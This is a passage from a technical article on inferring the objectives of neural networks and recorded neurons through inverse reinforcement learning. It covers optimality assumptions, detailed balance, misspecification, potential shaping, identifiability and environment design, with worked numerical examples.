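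They simulated seven units that received an image of seven pixels, each on or off. The relevant feature y was whether at least four pixels were on. The objective was to carry as much information about y as possible, minus the usual coding cost:

$$L = I(y;\sigma) - \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\tilde{\sigma}_i;\,\sigma, x)$$

This fits the earlier framework because the first term can be written as an average reward. The information about y equals the entropy of y, which the network cannot change, plus the average of log p(y(x)|σ). The reward is therefore

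$$r(\sigma, x) = \log p(y(x) \mid \sigma)$$

which measures how confidently someone who saw only the network's activity could give the right answer. If the activity implies the right answer with 90% probability, the reward is −0.11. If it implies the right answer with only 10% probability, the reward is −2.30. Because this reward depends on how the network behaves, the researchers had to alternate between recalculating the reward and optimising the units.

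All seven units ended up responding the same way. Their firing probability changed smoothly with the number of pixels that were on, so their responses showed no sign of a threshold at four. Chalk and colleagues then inferred the reward from the activity, again allowing it to differ across all 128 × 128 = 16,384 combinations of network state and image.

They plotted the inferred reward against the number of units firing, with one curve for each possible number of lit pixels. The curves for zero to three pixels coincided, and so did those for four to seven, which made the threshold obvious. The threshold appears in the reward because two images with the same y have the same reward in every network state, even if the units respond to them somewhat differently.

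After recovering the feature y, an analyst can also calculate log p(y|σ) from the recorded activity and check whether the inferred reward is proportional to it. If it isn't, the network may be sensitive to the feature without encoding it efficiently. For features with more than two values, Chalk and colleagues suggest grouping inputs that have similar rewards.

Both tests favoured the method, because the researchers had produced the networks with the same optimisation that the inference assumes. The networks had the right kind of coding cost, updated one unit at a time, and were optimised for a single shared reward. Recovering that reward shows that the calculation can be reversed given enough data, but not that a retina, or an artificial network after ordinary training, behaves like these networks.

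The researchers optimised the eight-unit network with a coding cost based on the average firing rate of the whole population, but they could infer the reward equally well using each unit's own average, because all eight units had the same average rate. Real circuits are more varied. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) cites evidence for at least 32 functional types of output cell in the mouse retina.

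### From simulations to recordings

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published work applying the 2021 method to recorded neurons or to an ordinarily trained network. Even the review by Virgili and Marre, one of whom helped develop the method, describes the field as still mostly top-down.

Researchers commonly choose between objectives by training an artificial network on each one and checking which network's units most resemble recorded neurons, an approach described in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*. They have done this for several areas of the brain, including visual and auditory cortex, but the method can find the right objective only if it is among those tried.

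Other studies use inverse reinforcement learning but treat the whole animal or language model as the agent, rather than its individual units. *NeuRL* (2022) infers a reward from an animal's behaviour and then learns to decode that reward from the animal's neural activity. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) infers rewards from what language models write.

In *Inferring Inference*, Raju, Li and colleagues (2023) do start from neural activity, but they look for an algorithm instead of an objective. They assume the brain estimates hidden causes of what it senses by passing messages between related variables. They trained an artificial network to follow a known algorithm of this kind, then recovered the variables, the connections between them and the message rule from the activity of 500 units. With only 100 short sequences, models that assumed this structure predicted new activity much better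 than a generic model. This suggests that the right assumptions can make up for a shortage of data, which is also the hope behind the quadratic value function. But this was another simulation in which the researchers knew the assumptions were right.

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, grew rat neurons on a dish fitted with electrodes and stimulated them with patterns that mixed two hidden signals. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. The researchers modelled the culture as a one-layer network and worked backwards from its response equation to a cost function that the network would be minimising. Using data from only the first ten sessions, they predicted how the connection strengths would change, with an error below 4% up to the last session.

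That is a success in inferring an objective from living neurons. However, the choice of model had already fixed the form of the cost function, which was equivalent to variational free energy, a measure of how poorly an internal model accounts for its inputs. The recordings supplied the parameters, such as firing thresholds. They could not have revealed an objective of a completely different form, which the 2021 method is meant to be able to do.

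Park and Pillow (2026, *Bayesian efficient coding*) compared a family of objectives on recordings from blowflies. Each objective penalises the error in reconstructing a stimulus from a neuron's response, raised to a power p. A large p penalises big errors especially heavily, and as p approaches zero the objective becomes the traditional one of maximising information. For a cell that signals contrast, the typical error in predicting the cell's responses was 0.051 with the traditional objective and 0.015 with p = 1/2. They tested no powers between zero and 1/2, so one of those might fit even better.

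Their second example was H1, a fly neuron that responds to horizontal motion. The best-fitting power was 5.75 if they assumed that the neuron was adapted to the bell-shaped distribution of motion used in the laboratory, and 8.5 if extreme motion was more common, as it is for a fly in free flight. Park and Pillow therefore caution that neither number establishes what H1 is optimising.

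## Checking the assumption that the network is optimal

Chalk and colleagues call the network's optimality a central tenet of their work, and warn that the results could mislead if a recorded network is only approximately optimal. A false assumption of optimality often won't lead to a poor fit to the recording.

### What a perfect fit shows

Take any joint distribution p(σ) that gives every state some probability. It could describe which of eight weather stations have rain on a given day. Now build a network without input whose units sample from the conditionals of this distribution, so that unit i takes each value with probability $p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})$ when its turn comes. This network simulates the weather and has no objective. But suppose an analyst calculates the value of each state from its frequency, as in the previous section, and puts these values into the soft-optimal policy.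 The numerator for unit i becomes

$$p(\sigma_i)\, e^{v(\sigma)/(n\lambda)} = \frac{p(\sigma)}{\prod_{j \neq i} p(\sigma_j)} \propto p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})$$

because only p(σ) varies while the other units stay fixed. These are exactly the response probabilities the network already had, and the Bellman equation converts the values into rewards. The weather simulator therefore gets a reward function that fits it perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the network is optimal.

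The assumption does rule out networks whose units don't fit a single joint distribution. Eight units without input have 8 × 128 = 1,024 response probabilities, while a joint distribution over their 256 states has only 255 free numbers. A network with independently random response probabilities would therefore almost certainly violate the assumption.

The smallest example of a failure has two units. Unit A copies B with probability 0.9, and B does the opposite of A with probability 0.9. Each fires half the time. A's responses imply that agreeing is worth 2λ log 9 = 4.39λ more than disagreeing, but B's imply that it is worth 4.39λ less, so no shared value function can fit both.

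Adding an input changes little. The units must then be consistent with a separate joint distribution for each value of the input. In the eight-unit network with its two-valued input, these distributions have 510 free parameters, which determine 2,048 response probabilities. Any network that meets this condition can again be fitted perfectly, provided the current input helps to predict the next one.

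### Networks that run in circles

The copying pair also moves through its states in a preferred order. When both units are firing, B tends to fall silent first, then A, and then B starts firing again, followed by A. All four states are equally common, but at each step the pair moves forward round this loop with probability 0.45 and backward with probability 0.05.

A network obeys detailed balance if every transition happens as often as its reverse, which means there is no net circulation among states:

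$$p(\sigma)\,p(\sigma' \mid \sigma) = p(\sigma')\,p(\sigma \mid \sigma')$$

Every soft-optimal network without input has this property. If σ and σ′ differ only in unit i, the left-hand side is

$$\frac{1}{n}\; p(\sigma_{/i})\; p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})\; p(\sigma'_i \mid \sigma_{/i})$$

and swapping the old and new values of the unit leaves it unchanged. A recording of the network would have the same statistics played backwards.

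Chalk and colleagues simulated a ring of 12 units and rewarded states in which exactly four neighbouring units were active. The optimised network produced a hill of activity that drifted around the ring. Under detailed balance, such a hill must drift clockwise as often as anticlockwise.

A network that produces a walking rhythm has to go through its states in order, so it can't be optimal in this framework, however well it produces the rhythm. The reward scores states without regard to their order. Including recent time steps in the state would let the reward depend on order, but the short formula for the reward would no longer apply.

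The copying pair visits all four states equally often, so an analyst who used that formula anyway would assign the same reward to every state and miss the strong interaction between the units.

Lynn, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of local irreversibility in complex interacting systems*, looked for such circulation in recordings from the retina. Their measure compares the frequency P(σ→σ′) of each transition with that of its reverse:

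$$\dot I = \sum_{\sigma,\sigma'} P(\sigma \to \sigma') \log_2 \frac{P(\sigma \to \sigma')}{P(\sigma' \to \sigma)}$$

For a stationary Markov process, this quantity is zero exactly when detailed balance holds. For the copying pair, it is 1.27 bits per step. It was significantly above zero in about two-thirds of the groups of up to five retinal cells, even when the film shown to the retina was statistically the same forwards and backwards. Most of the effect came from interactions between pairs of cells.

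This finding doesn't refute optimality, because the retina was responding to an input. If one cell reacts quickly to a change in light and another reacts slowly, they will change in a fixed order even when the film has no preferred direction. A better test would hold the image still and look for circulation in the remaining activity. But unrecorded cells can't explain the result on their own, because if a whole network obeys detailed balance, so does every group of cells within it.

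Brain scans of people at rest come closer to the case without input. Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, analysed scans of 590 adults at rest and during seven tasks, grouping the activity of 100 brain regions into eight states. At rest, the brain nearly obeyed detailed balance, although the remaining circulation was statistically significant. Entropy production was 20 times higher than at rest during a task that involved moving parts of the body. It also doubled in the harder version of a memory task, although people responded equally often in both versions.

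The resting result is weak evidence for detailed balance among neurons, because each brain region contains a huge number of them and merging states can hide circulation. Merging can't create circulation, so the circulation during tasks is unlikely to be a product of the grouping. Lynn and colleagues also showed in a simulation that two units circulate if one influences the other more strongly than the other influences it. Connections in the brain are generally asymmetric in this way, and ordinary training doesn't favour symmetric weights in an artificial network, so many trained recurrent networks would presumably fail the test too.

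### Optimal only at fixed firing rates

Even when a network obeys detailed balance, its behaviour isn't optimal under the inferred reward. For instance, the earlier pair of units that agree 80% of the time would get more reward by firing constantly.

The observed behaviour is not even a local maximum if firing rates can change. Suppose one unit raises its firing probability from 0.8 to 0.9 when its partner is firing, and from 0.2 to 0.3 when its partner is silent. The partner responds as before. The two now agree 81% of the time, their total coding cost falls slightly, and the score rises from 1.83λ to 1.87λ. By symmetry, lowering both probabilities by 0.1 would raise the score by the same amount.

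The observed behaviour is a stationary point, where a tiny change in the responses barely changes the score. It is the best either unit can do alone only if the coding cost keeps comparing responses with a firing rate of one half. With that comparison, a unit that always fires has a coding cost of 0.69λ, so if both units always fire, they score only 1.39λ. "Optimal" in the inverse method therefore means optimal with the average firing rates taken as given.

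In the eight-unit network, Chalk and colleagues measured each unit's cost against the population's average rate. That adjustment doesn't help here, because when both units always fire, the population average is also 100% and the cost is still zero. A fixed target rate or a penalty per spike would help, but either would be a further assumption about the network.

### Rational, anti-rational and indifferent

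Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals when the observer knows neither the reward nor how rationally the agent pursues it. They call the link between the two a planner, a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy π. For every policy and every reward, there is some planner that connects them. In particular, three very different pairs always produce the same policy:

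| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C might thus be maximising a reward for that temperature, minimising a reward for any other temperature, or following its switching rule without any reward. Observing it in more rooms would not distinguish the first two descriptions, because reversing the reward and also switching from maximising to minimising leaves the behaviour unchanged in every room.

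When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and its reward. Any such program needs almost nothing added to compute the policy, since it only has to run the planner on the reward. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to generate any of the three pairs in the table, so these pairs are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds very little length.

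They also argue that the correct description of a person would be longer, because it has to include that person's particular errors. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, but the rest doesn't depend on it, because even if the correct pair were as short as the others, we couldn't identify it by its simplicity.

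The rational and anti-rational descriptions make identical predictions, so the choice between them matters for identifying the network's function but not for predicting its behaviour. The indifferent description is easier to test, because a network with fixed responses would not readjust after losing a unit. This description could still match a network that does readjust, but only if its list of responses specified the changes in advance.

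Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that behaviour alone cannot supply. For an artificial network, one such assumption comes from its training, which adjusts the weights to improve a score and so is very unlikely to produce a network that systematically seeks the worst outcome. This is a good reason to dismiss the anti-rational description, but it doesn't identify the mistakes the network makes.

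An agent's mistakes can make its reward easier to infer if the observer knows what they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent that can approach either of two rewards near a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

Another approach is to learn an agent's typical errors instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored versions of this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One version learns a model of how the agent plans from tasks where the reward is known. Another starts with a model that is rational apart from random noise and adjusts it to fit the observed behaviour. The first should suit artificial networks well, because researchers can train as many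 networks as they like on objectives they choose and record the errors each one makes. But it works only if the network under study makes the same kinds of errors as the networks they trained.

### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

Under the soft-optimal policy, errors are random apart from a pull towards habitual actions, but real errors often follow other patterns. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk through a grid to a goal square. Some grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The model chose the best move 97% of the time, but 75% of its other moves took it towards the key. An observer who assumed that errors were random would probably infer that the model placed some value on keys. That might be true, since the behaviour fits a small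 preference for keys as well as a systematic error.

Limits on attention can likewise look like preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who don't notice every hazard. An analyst who assumes they notice everything may still be able to fit their behaviour by adding a reward for driving over ice to the model. Gaps in the data can cause a similar error. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's sensible decision can look like a mistake if the records omit something the doctor saw. The same problem arises when a recording misses some of a neuron's inputs.

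Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about an agent's behaviour still allow a sound inference of its reward. If the analyst assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, the inference has no guarantee when the agent departs from optimality in any way. If the analyst assumes an ordinary softmax policy instead, the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one as long as the agent's most likely action in each state is the best one. But if the reward must rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error in the softmax assumption is a wrong value of β.

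The habit term in Chalk and colleagues' formula can violate the condition that the most likely action is the best one. Suppose a unit in the eight-unit network fires a quarter of the time overall, and firing has an advantage of 0.5 in some state. With nλ = 0.91, the unit fires in that state with probability 0.37. An analyst who used the ordinary softmax, which has no habit term, would wrongly conclude that silence was better.

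Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an almost correct model is not guaranteed to yield an almost correct reward, although they had expected in 2022 that it would. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Almost all rewards are about 0.5 from a given one, but an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a distance close to 1.

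A tiny measurement error can reverse which behaviour the inferred reward favours. Suppose two units each fire half the time. If they agree 50.1% of the time, the inferred reward slightly favours agreement, but if they agree 49.9% of the time, it slightly favours disagreement. This case is not very worrying, because the reward is close to zero either way. But fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't remove the problem, because most of that size can come from a part of the reward that has no effect on behaviour.

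A slightly wrong discount rate can also cause serious errors. Many models multiply rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. Consider an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way. If the reward for going to the stop rises by 900 and the reward for the step after it falls by 1,000, the two changes cancel when γ = 0.9, because the later loss is worth 900 at the start. The behaviour then stays the same. When γ = 0.89, the loss is worth only 890, so the detour gains 10. Scaling up both changes would increase this gain, so even a very small error in γ can change which route the reward favours.

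Errors about how actions lead to new states are just as dangerous. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to step right is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so no behaviour in the slippery grid can distinguish them. If the grid were not slippery and the agent always moved straight, stepping right would earn 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

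These are worst cases, so they show that the method can't guarantee a good answer, but not how large the error usually is. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the possible rewards may exclude some of the bad cases. For example, the slippery grid needs a reward that depends on the direction of each move, whereas Chalk and colleagues' reward depends only on the current state and input.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. It assumes that the agent makes mistakes but is exactly soft-optimal for some reward close to the true one. Under this assumption, and with enough data, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the agent does. This is compatible with the 2024 theorems, which allow exactly the errors that amount to a small change in the reward. It is still disputed whether real agents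 make errors of this kind. A weak enough preference for useless keys might qualify, but unequal influences between units do not, because no shared reward produces them.

### Relaxing the assumption

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) has the analyst set a limit on how far the behaviour might fall short of optimal, without assuming any particular pattern of errors. The method then returns every reward for which the behaviour is within that limit. This makes the answer less specific, because a looser limit admits more rewards. The analyst also has to base the limit on something other than the behaviour.

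Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues took a different route in their 2021 work on neural optimality. They assume that the objective U is known but that the system meets it only approximately. Before looking at the data, they give each setting θ of the system's parameters a probability

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{\beta U(\theta)}$$

where β sets how strongly they expect the system to favour good settings. If β is zero, the objective has no influence, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best settings. The recording then updates these probabilities in the usual Bayesian way. With little data, the objective helps to fill the gaps, while with plenty of data the estimate can move away from the optimum if the neuron isn't there. In their model neuron with four equally good settings, all four would start out equally likely and the data would choose between them.

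This approach works for imperfect networks, but it requires the analyst to guess the objective in advance, which the inverse approach was meant to avoid. Chalk and colleagues suggest combining the two to handle cases where the objective is unknown and the network meets it only approximately. They expect this to require a narrower range of possible rewards, because otherwise the analyst could explain any behaviour either by changing the reward or by allowing for more error.

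## Finding out which objectives the data cannot tell apart

More than one reward function may fit the data, even if the optimality model is exactly right and the recording is so long that the analyst knows every response probability. A reward is identifiable if the available data could in principle single it out. Identifiability depends on which variables the reward can be a function of and on how many environments the analyst has seen.

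### Rescaling and potential shaping

Observing a perfectly optimal agent in more environments never rules out the all-zero reward, because every policy is optimal under that reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that such an agent's behaviour also never changes if its reward is multiplied by a positive number or if the same constant is added to every state's reward. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this kind of ambiguity as superficial. They are more concerned about rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in some other environment.

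The behaviour of a soft-optimal agent reveals more about its reward, because how often it makes mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one action to another. The zero reward no longer fits every policy, and the scale of the reward is fixed once λ is known. But a larger family of other rewards still fits the same behaviour.

Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), known as its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

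$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential shaping, and it works like a loan. An agent receives γΦ when it enters a state with potential Φ, and repays Φ when it leaves one step later. The detour in the previous section was an example. To see that shaping never changes the best policy, add up the extra terms along any path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

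Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the starting state's potential remains. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper that introduced this result, also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping or rescaling can alter the best policy in some environment.

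### A reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy. Their agent earns a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ, instead of paying a coding cost, so its policy is an ordinary softmax without the habit term. It satisfies

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - V(s)$$

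where V is the value function, including the bonus. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

One normally calculates V from the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that an analyst who knows only the policy can put any function V into this formula and get a reward that fits that policy.

The proof is short. For a softmax agent, the value of a state must satisfy

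$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the reward above, each term in the sum becomes $\pi(a \mid s)\,e^{V(s)/\lambda}$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side equals V(s), as required. When γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the chosen V is the agent's value function and its policy is the observed one.

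Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces the result to economists who study how people make sequences of choices, and states that two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping. More data from the same environment can't remove this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also take any value in situations the agent has no chance of reaching.

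### Two states, worked by hand

In this example, an agent has two states, A and B, and two actions, "switch" and "stay", with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. In A it switches to B with probability 0.8, and in B it stays with probability 0.8. The table compares the rewards for V = 0 everywhere with those for V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 1.

| State and action | Reward if V = 0 | Reward if V(A) = 0, V(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
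| A, switch | −0.22 | −0.72 |
| A, stay | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| B, stay | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| B, switch | −1.61 | −0.61 |

Both columns reproduce the policy exactly, but they imply different reasons for it. If V = 0, the agent goes from A to B only because it likes switching in A, whereas if V(B) = 1, it goes partly because it likes being in B afterwards.

Now suppose that "switch" stops working in A, so that both actions leave the agent there, and that the agent adjusts to this. Only the immediate rewards matter for its choice. If V = 0, the odds of choosing "switch" are still e^(1.61 − 0.22) = 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If V(B) = 1, they fall to about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 0.71. In general, the odds are

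$$\frac{\pi(\text{switch} \mid A)}{\pi(\text{stay} \mid A)} = 4\,e^{-[V(B) - V(A)]/2}$$

Since V is arbitrary, the original behaviour is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1.

The choice V = 0 is more common than it looks. Cao and colleagues observe that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect treats the value function as constant. These methods implicitly assume that the agent doesn't look ahead.

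### Why the 2021 method can expect one answer

Chalk and colleagues describe their inference problem as "generally well-posed", with a unique reward, whenever the coding cost is not zero. This is compatible with the theorem because their reward depends only on the state, not on the action taken, and they assume the analyst knows how actions change the state.

In the two-state example, a reward that depends only on the state must be the same for both actions. In A, this requires

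$$\log 0.8 - 0.5\,V(B) = \log 0.2 - 0.5\,V(A)$$

and therefore V(B) − V(A) = 2 log 4 ≈ 2.77. State B gives the same equation. The reward is now unique apart from a constant, with B worth 2.77 more than A. It predicts that the agent will choose "switch" with probability 0.50 once the action stops working, because both actions then have the same result.

The data can show that the restriction to states is wrong. If the agent stayed in B with probability 0.6, its behaviour there would imply a difference of 0.81, but its behaviour in A implies 2.77, so no state-only reward would fit. But a perfect fit doesn't prove the restriction right, because an agent that liked switching for its own sake, as in the V = 0 column, would behave exactly like one that cared only about being in B.

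Even a state-only reward is not always identifiable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues proved that, when actions have deterministic outcomes, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. (The same holds for random outcomes if there are enough different actions.) A chessboard fails this test if the agent has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. Each move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no link joins a black square to a white one. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from every white one then does not change behaviour. The maze in the 2021 paper avoids this problem because an agent that walks into a barrier stays where it is, so it can reach squares of both colours from a square beside a barrier.

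The same reasoning applies to a network, although Chalk and colleagues use long-run averages instead of discounting. Each unit's response depends on the difference in value between two network states that differ only in that unit. Any state can be reached from any other by changing one unit at a time, so when the network has no input, these differences determine all the values up to a constant.

When the network receives an input, which objectives the data can tell apart also depends on how predictable that input is. The units respond to the current input, but the reward for the resulting state depends on the next one. In the eight-unit network, the input rarely flips, so its current value usually predicts the next. If it flipped with probability 0.5, the units could do no better than optimise for the average reward over both inputs. Rewarding two spikes under −1 and six under +1 would then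 produce the same behaviour as rewarding six under −1 and two under +1.

Some ambiguity remains even with a predictable input. Adding 5 to the reward of every network state whenever x = +1 doesn't change which responses are optimal, because the network can't influence x. An analyst who interprets the reward by plotting one curve for each image, as in the efficient-coding test, should therefore compare the curves' shapes and ignore their vertical offsets.

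### Watching the agent in several environments

In the two-state example, an analyst could tell the candidate rewards apart by breaking the switch. A probability of 0.71 would mean that V(B) − V(A) = 1, and the formula would then give the whole reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are typically enough in other cases too, provided the agent has the same reward in both. The environments can differ in what the actions do or in the discount factor. With n states and k actions, the two policies give nk equations, one for each state and action. There are 2n unknowns, which are the values of the states in the two environments.

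Two environments are not enough if they leave the same ambiguity. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the original reward into the same new reward. On the chessboard, for example, rearranging the walls wouldn't remove the ambiguity as long as every move still took the agent to a square of the other colour. The ambiguity would be harmless in all those mazes and would matter only if the agent could stay on the same square.

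Cao and colleagues warn that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

A deadline can help tell objectives apart, as a second environment can. An agent has less future reward to consider as the deadline approaches, and if it has nothing to gain afterwards, its last choice depends only on immediate rewards. In the two-state example, an agent making its last choice in A would switch with probability 0.80 if V = 0 and 0.71 if V(B) = 1, as if the switch were broken. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which observing how the policy changes as a known deadline approaches identifies the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, and the analyst must know the value of the final state.

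For a recorded circuit, a second environment could be a new set of stimulus statistics. Chalk and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the full reward may sometimes require recordings from several environments. If the circuit adjusts only partly to a new environment, the analyst could mistake the incomplete adjustment for a different reward.

Arghal and colleagues doubt that this approach will work for agents built on language models. In their view, it requires an agent that observes its situation fully, maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. In a small simulated world, the observer can design the environments, but the other requirements depend on the agent. An agent may also misjudge how a new environment works, which adds another source of ambiguity.

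### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh asked how few environments an experimenter would need with complete freedom to design them. Their agent is perfectly optimal, and its reward depends only on the state. The procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in a state forever or move back and forth between it and its partner. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each experiment tests every pair at once and eliminates half the candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst state.
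2. In each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. On a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the state is worth 1 − α.

Each experiment in the second stage can test all the states in parallel, halving the uncertainty about each one. The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments would be enough.

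Real experimenters can't arrange arbitrary gambles, so Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's inferred reward averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. They proposed choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case, and proved that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

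Choosing environments differs from asking an expert what to do in particular states. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such questions mainly reduce uncertainty about the expert's policy, so they would be useless in the two-state example, where the policy is already known exactly.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to soft-optimal agents and a fixed list of environments. The method first cycles through the list until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. An environment is informative about a part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change the agent's behaviour there. The method's worst-case loss is the loss from using the inferred reward instead of the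 true one in the worst environment on the list. After n rounds, this loss shrinks roughly as 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list.

In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. But it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. For environments outside the list, the guarantee includes an error that more data can't remove, because those environments may depend on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

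Predicting behaviour in a new environment doesn't always require fully identifying the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee successful transfer without it.

### Restricting or penalising the reward

If only one environment is available, the analyst has to add an assumption about the reward. Economists often fix the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in each state. In a standard model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacement, because the price of a new engine is known. Kang calls fixing the anchor's reward a normalisation, since it doesn't limit which policies the model can fit.

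It does affect predictions, however. Suppose the analyst of the two-state agent assumes that staying earns 0 in both states. The formula then gives V(A) = 3.22 and V(B) = 0.45, and predicts that once "switch" stops working, the agent will still choose it with probability 0.94. Under the state-only assumption, the same data gave a probability of 0.50. The predictions are therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the anchor's value, which is strong for the price of an engine but probably weak for a neuron that stays silent.

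More elaborate algorithms still need assumptions. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from an imitator's, and is meant to split the resulting score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that, even if training is perfect, the score is just log π(a|s), which the analyst could have estimated by counting actions. The split is reliable only under further conditions, including a reward that depends only on the state and actions with deterministic outcomes.

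Another option is to prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that can change over time, where the analyst can choose a different value function at every step. It narrows the possibilities by favouring rewards that change only occasionally or are built from a few shared features.

Chalk and colleagues compared three assumptions about the reward for their ring of 12 units: that only a few states are rewarded, that the reward depends on pairs of units, and that it depends only on how many units are active. All three matched the true reward reasonably well, averaged over the states the network visited. But the third assumption failed to predict how the network's activity would change when the coding cost increased, while the other two succeeded. The true reward required four neighbouring units to be active, and a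 count can't distinguish these from four active units scattered around the ring.

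## Inferring objectives when the network acts on memory and belief

Chalk and colleagues record every unit, so they know the full state on which each unit acts. An analyst who sees only a recurrent network's inputs and outputs doesn't know that state. Because the network has a memory, it can respond differently to the same input on two occasions. An odd action might therefore come from an unexpected goal, or from an ordinary goal combined with a mistaken belief.

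*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes an example from cognitive science. A hungry student sets out to eat at a food truck. There are two parking spots, three kinds of truck (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), and a wall that blocks the view. The student walks past a Korean truck, looks behind the wall, finds a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The detour makes sense if the student likes Mexican food best and hoped to find it behind the wall, but it would be pointless for someone who already knew where the trucks were. A 2017 model by Baker and colleagues infers preferences and beliefs together from such paths, and its inferences closely matched those of human observers.

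### Belief states

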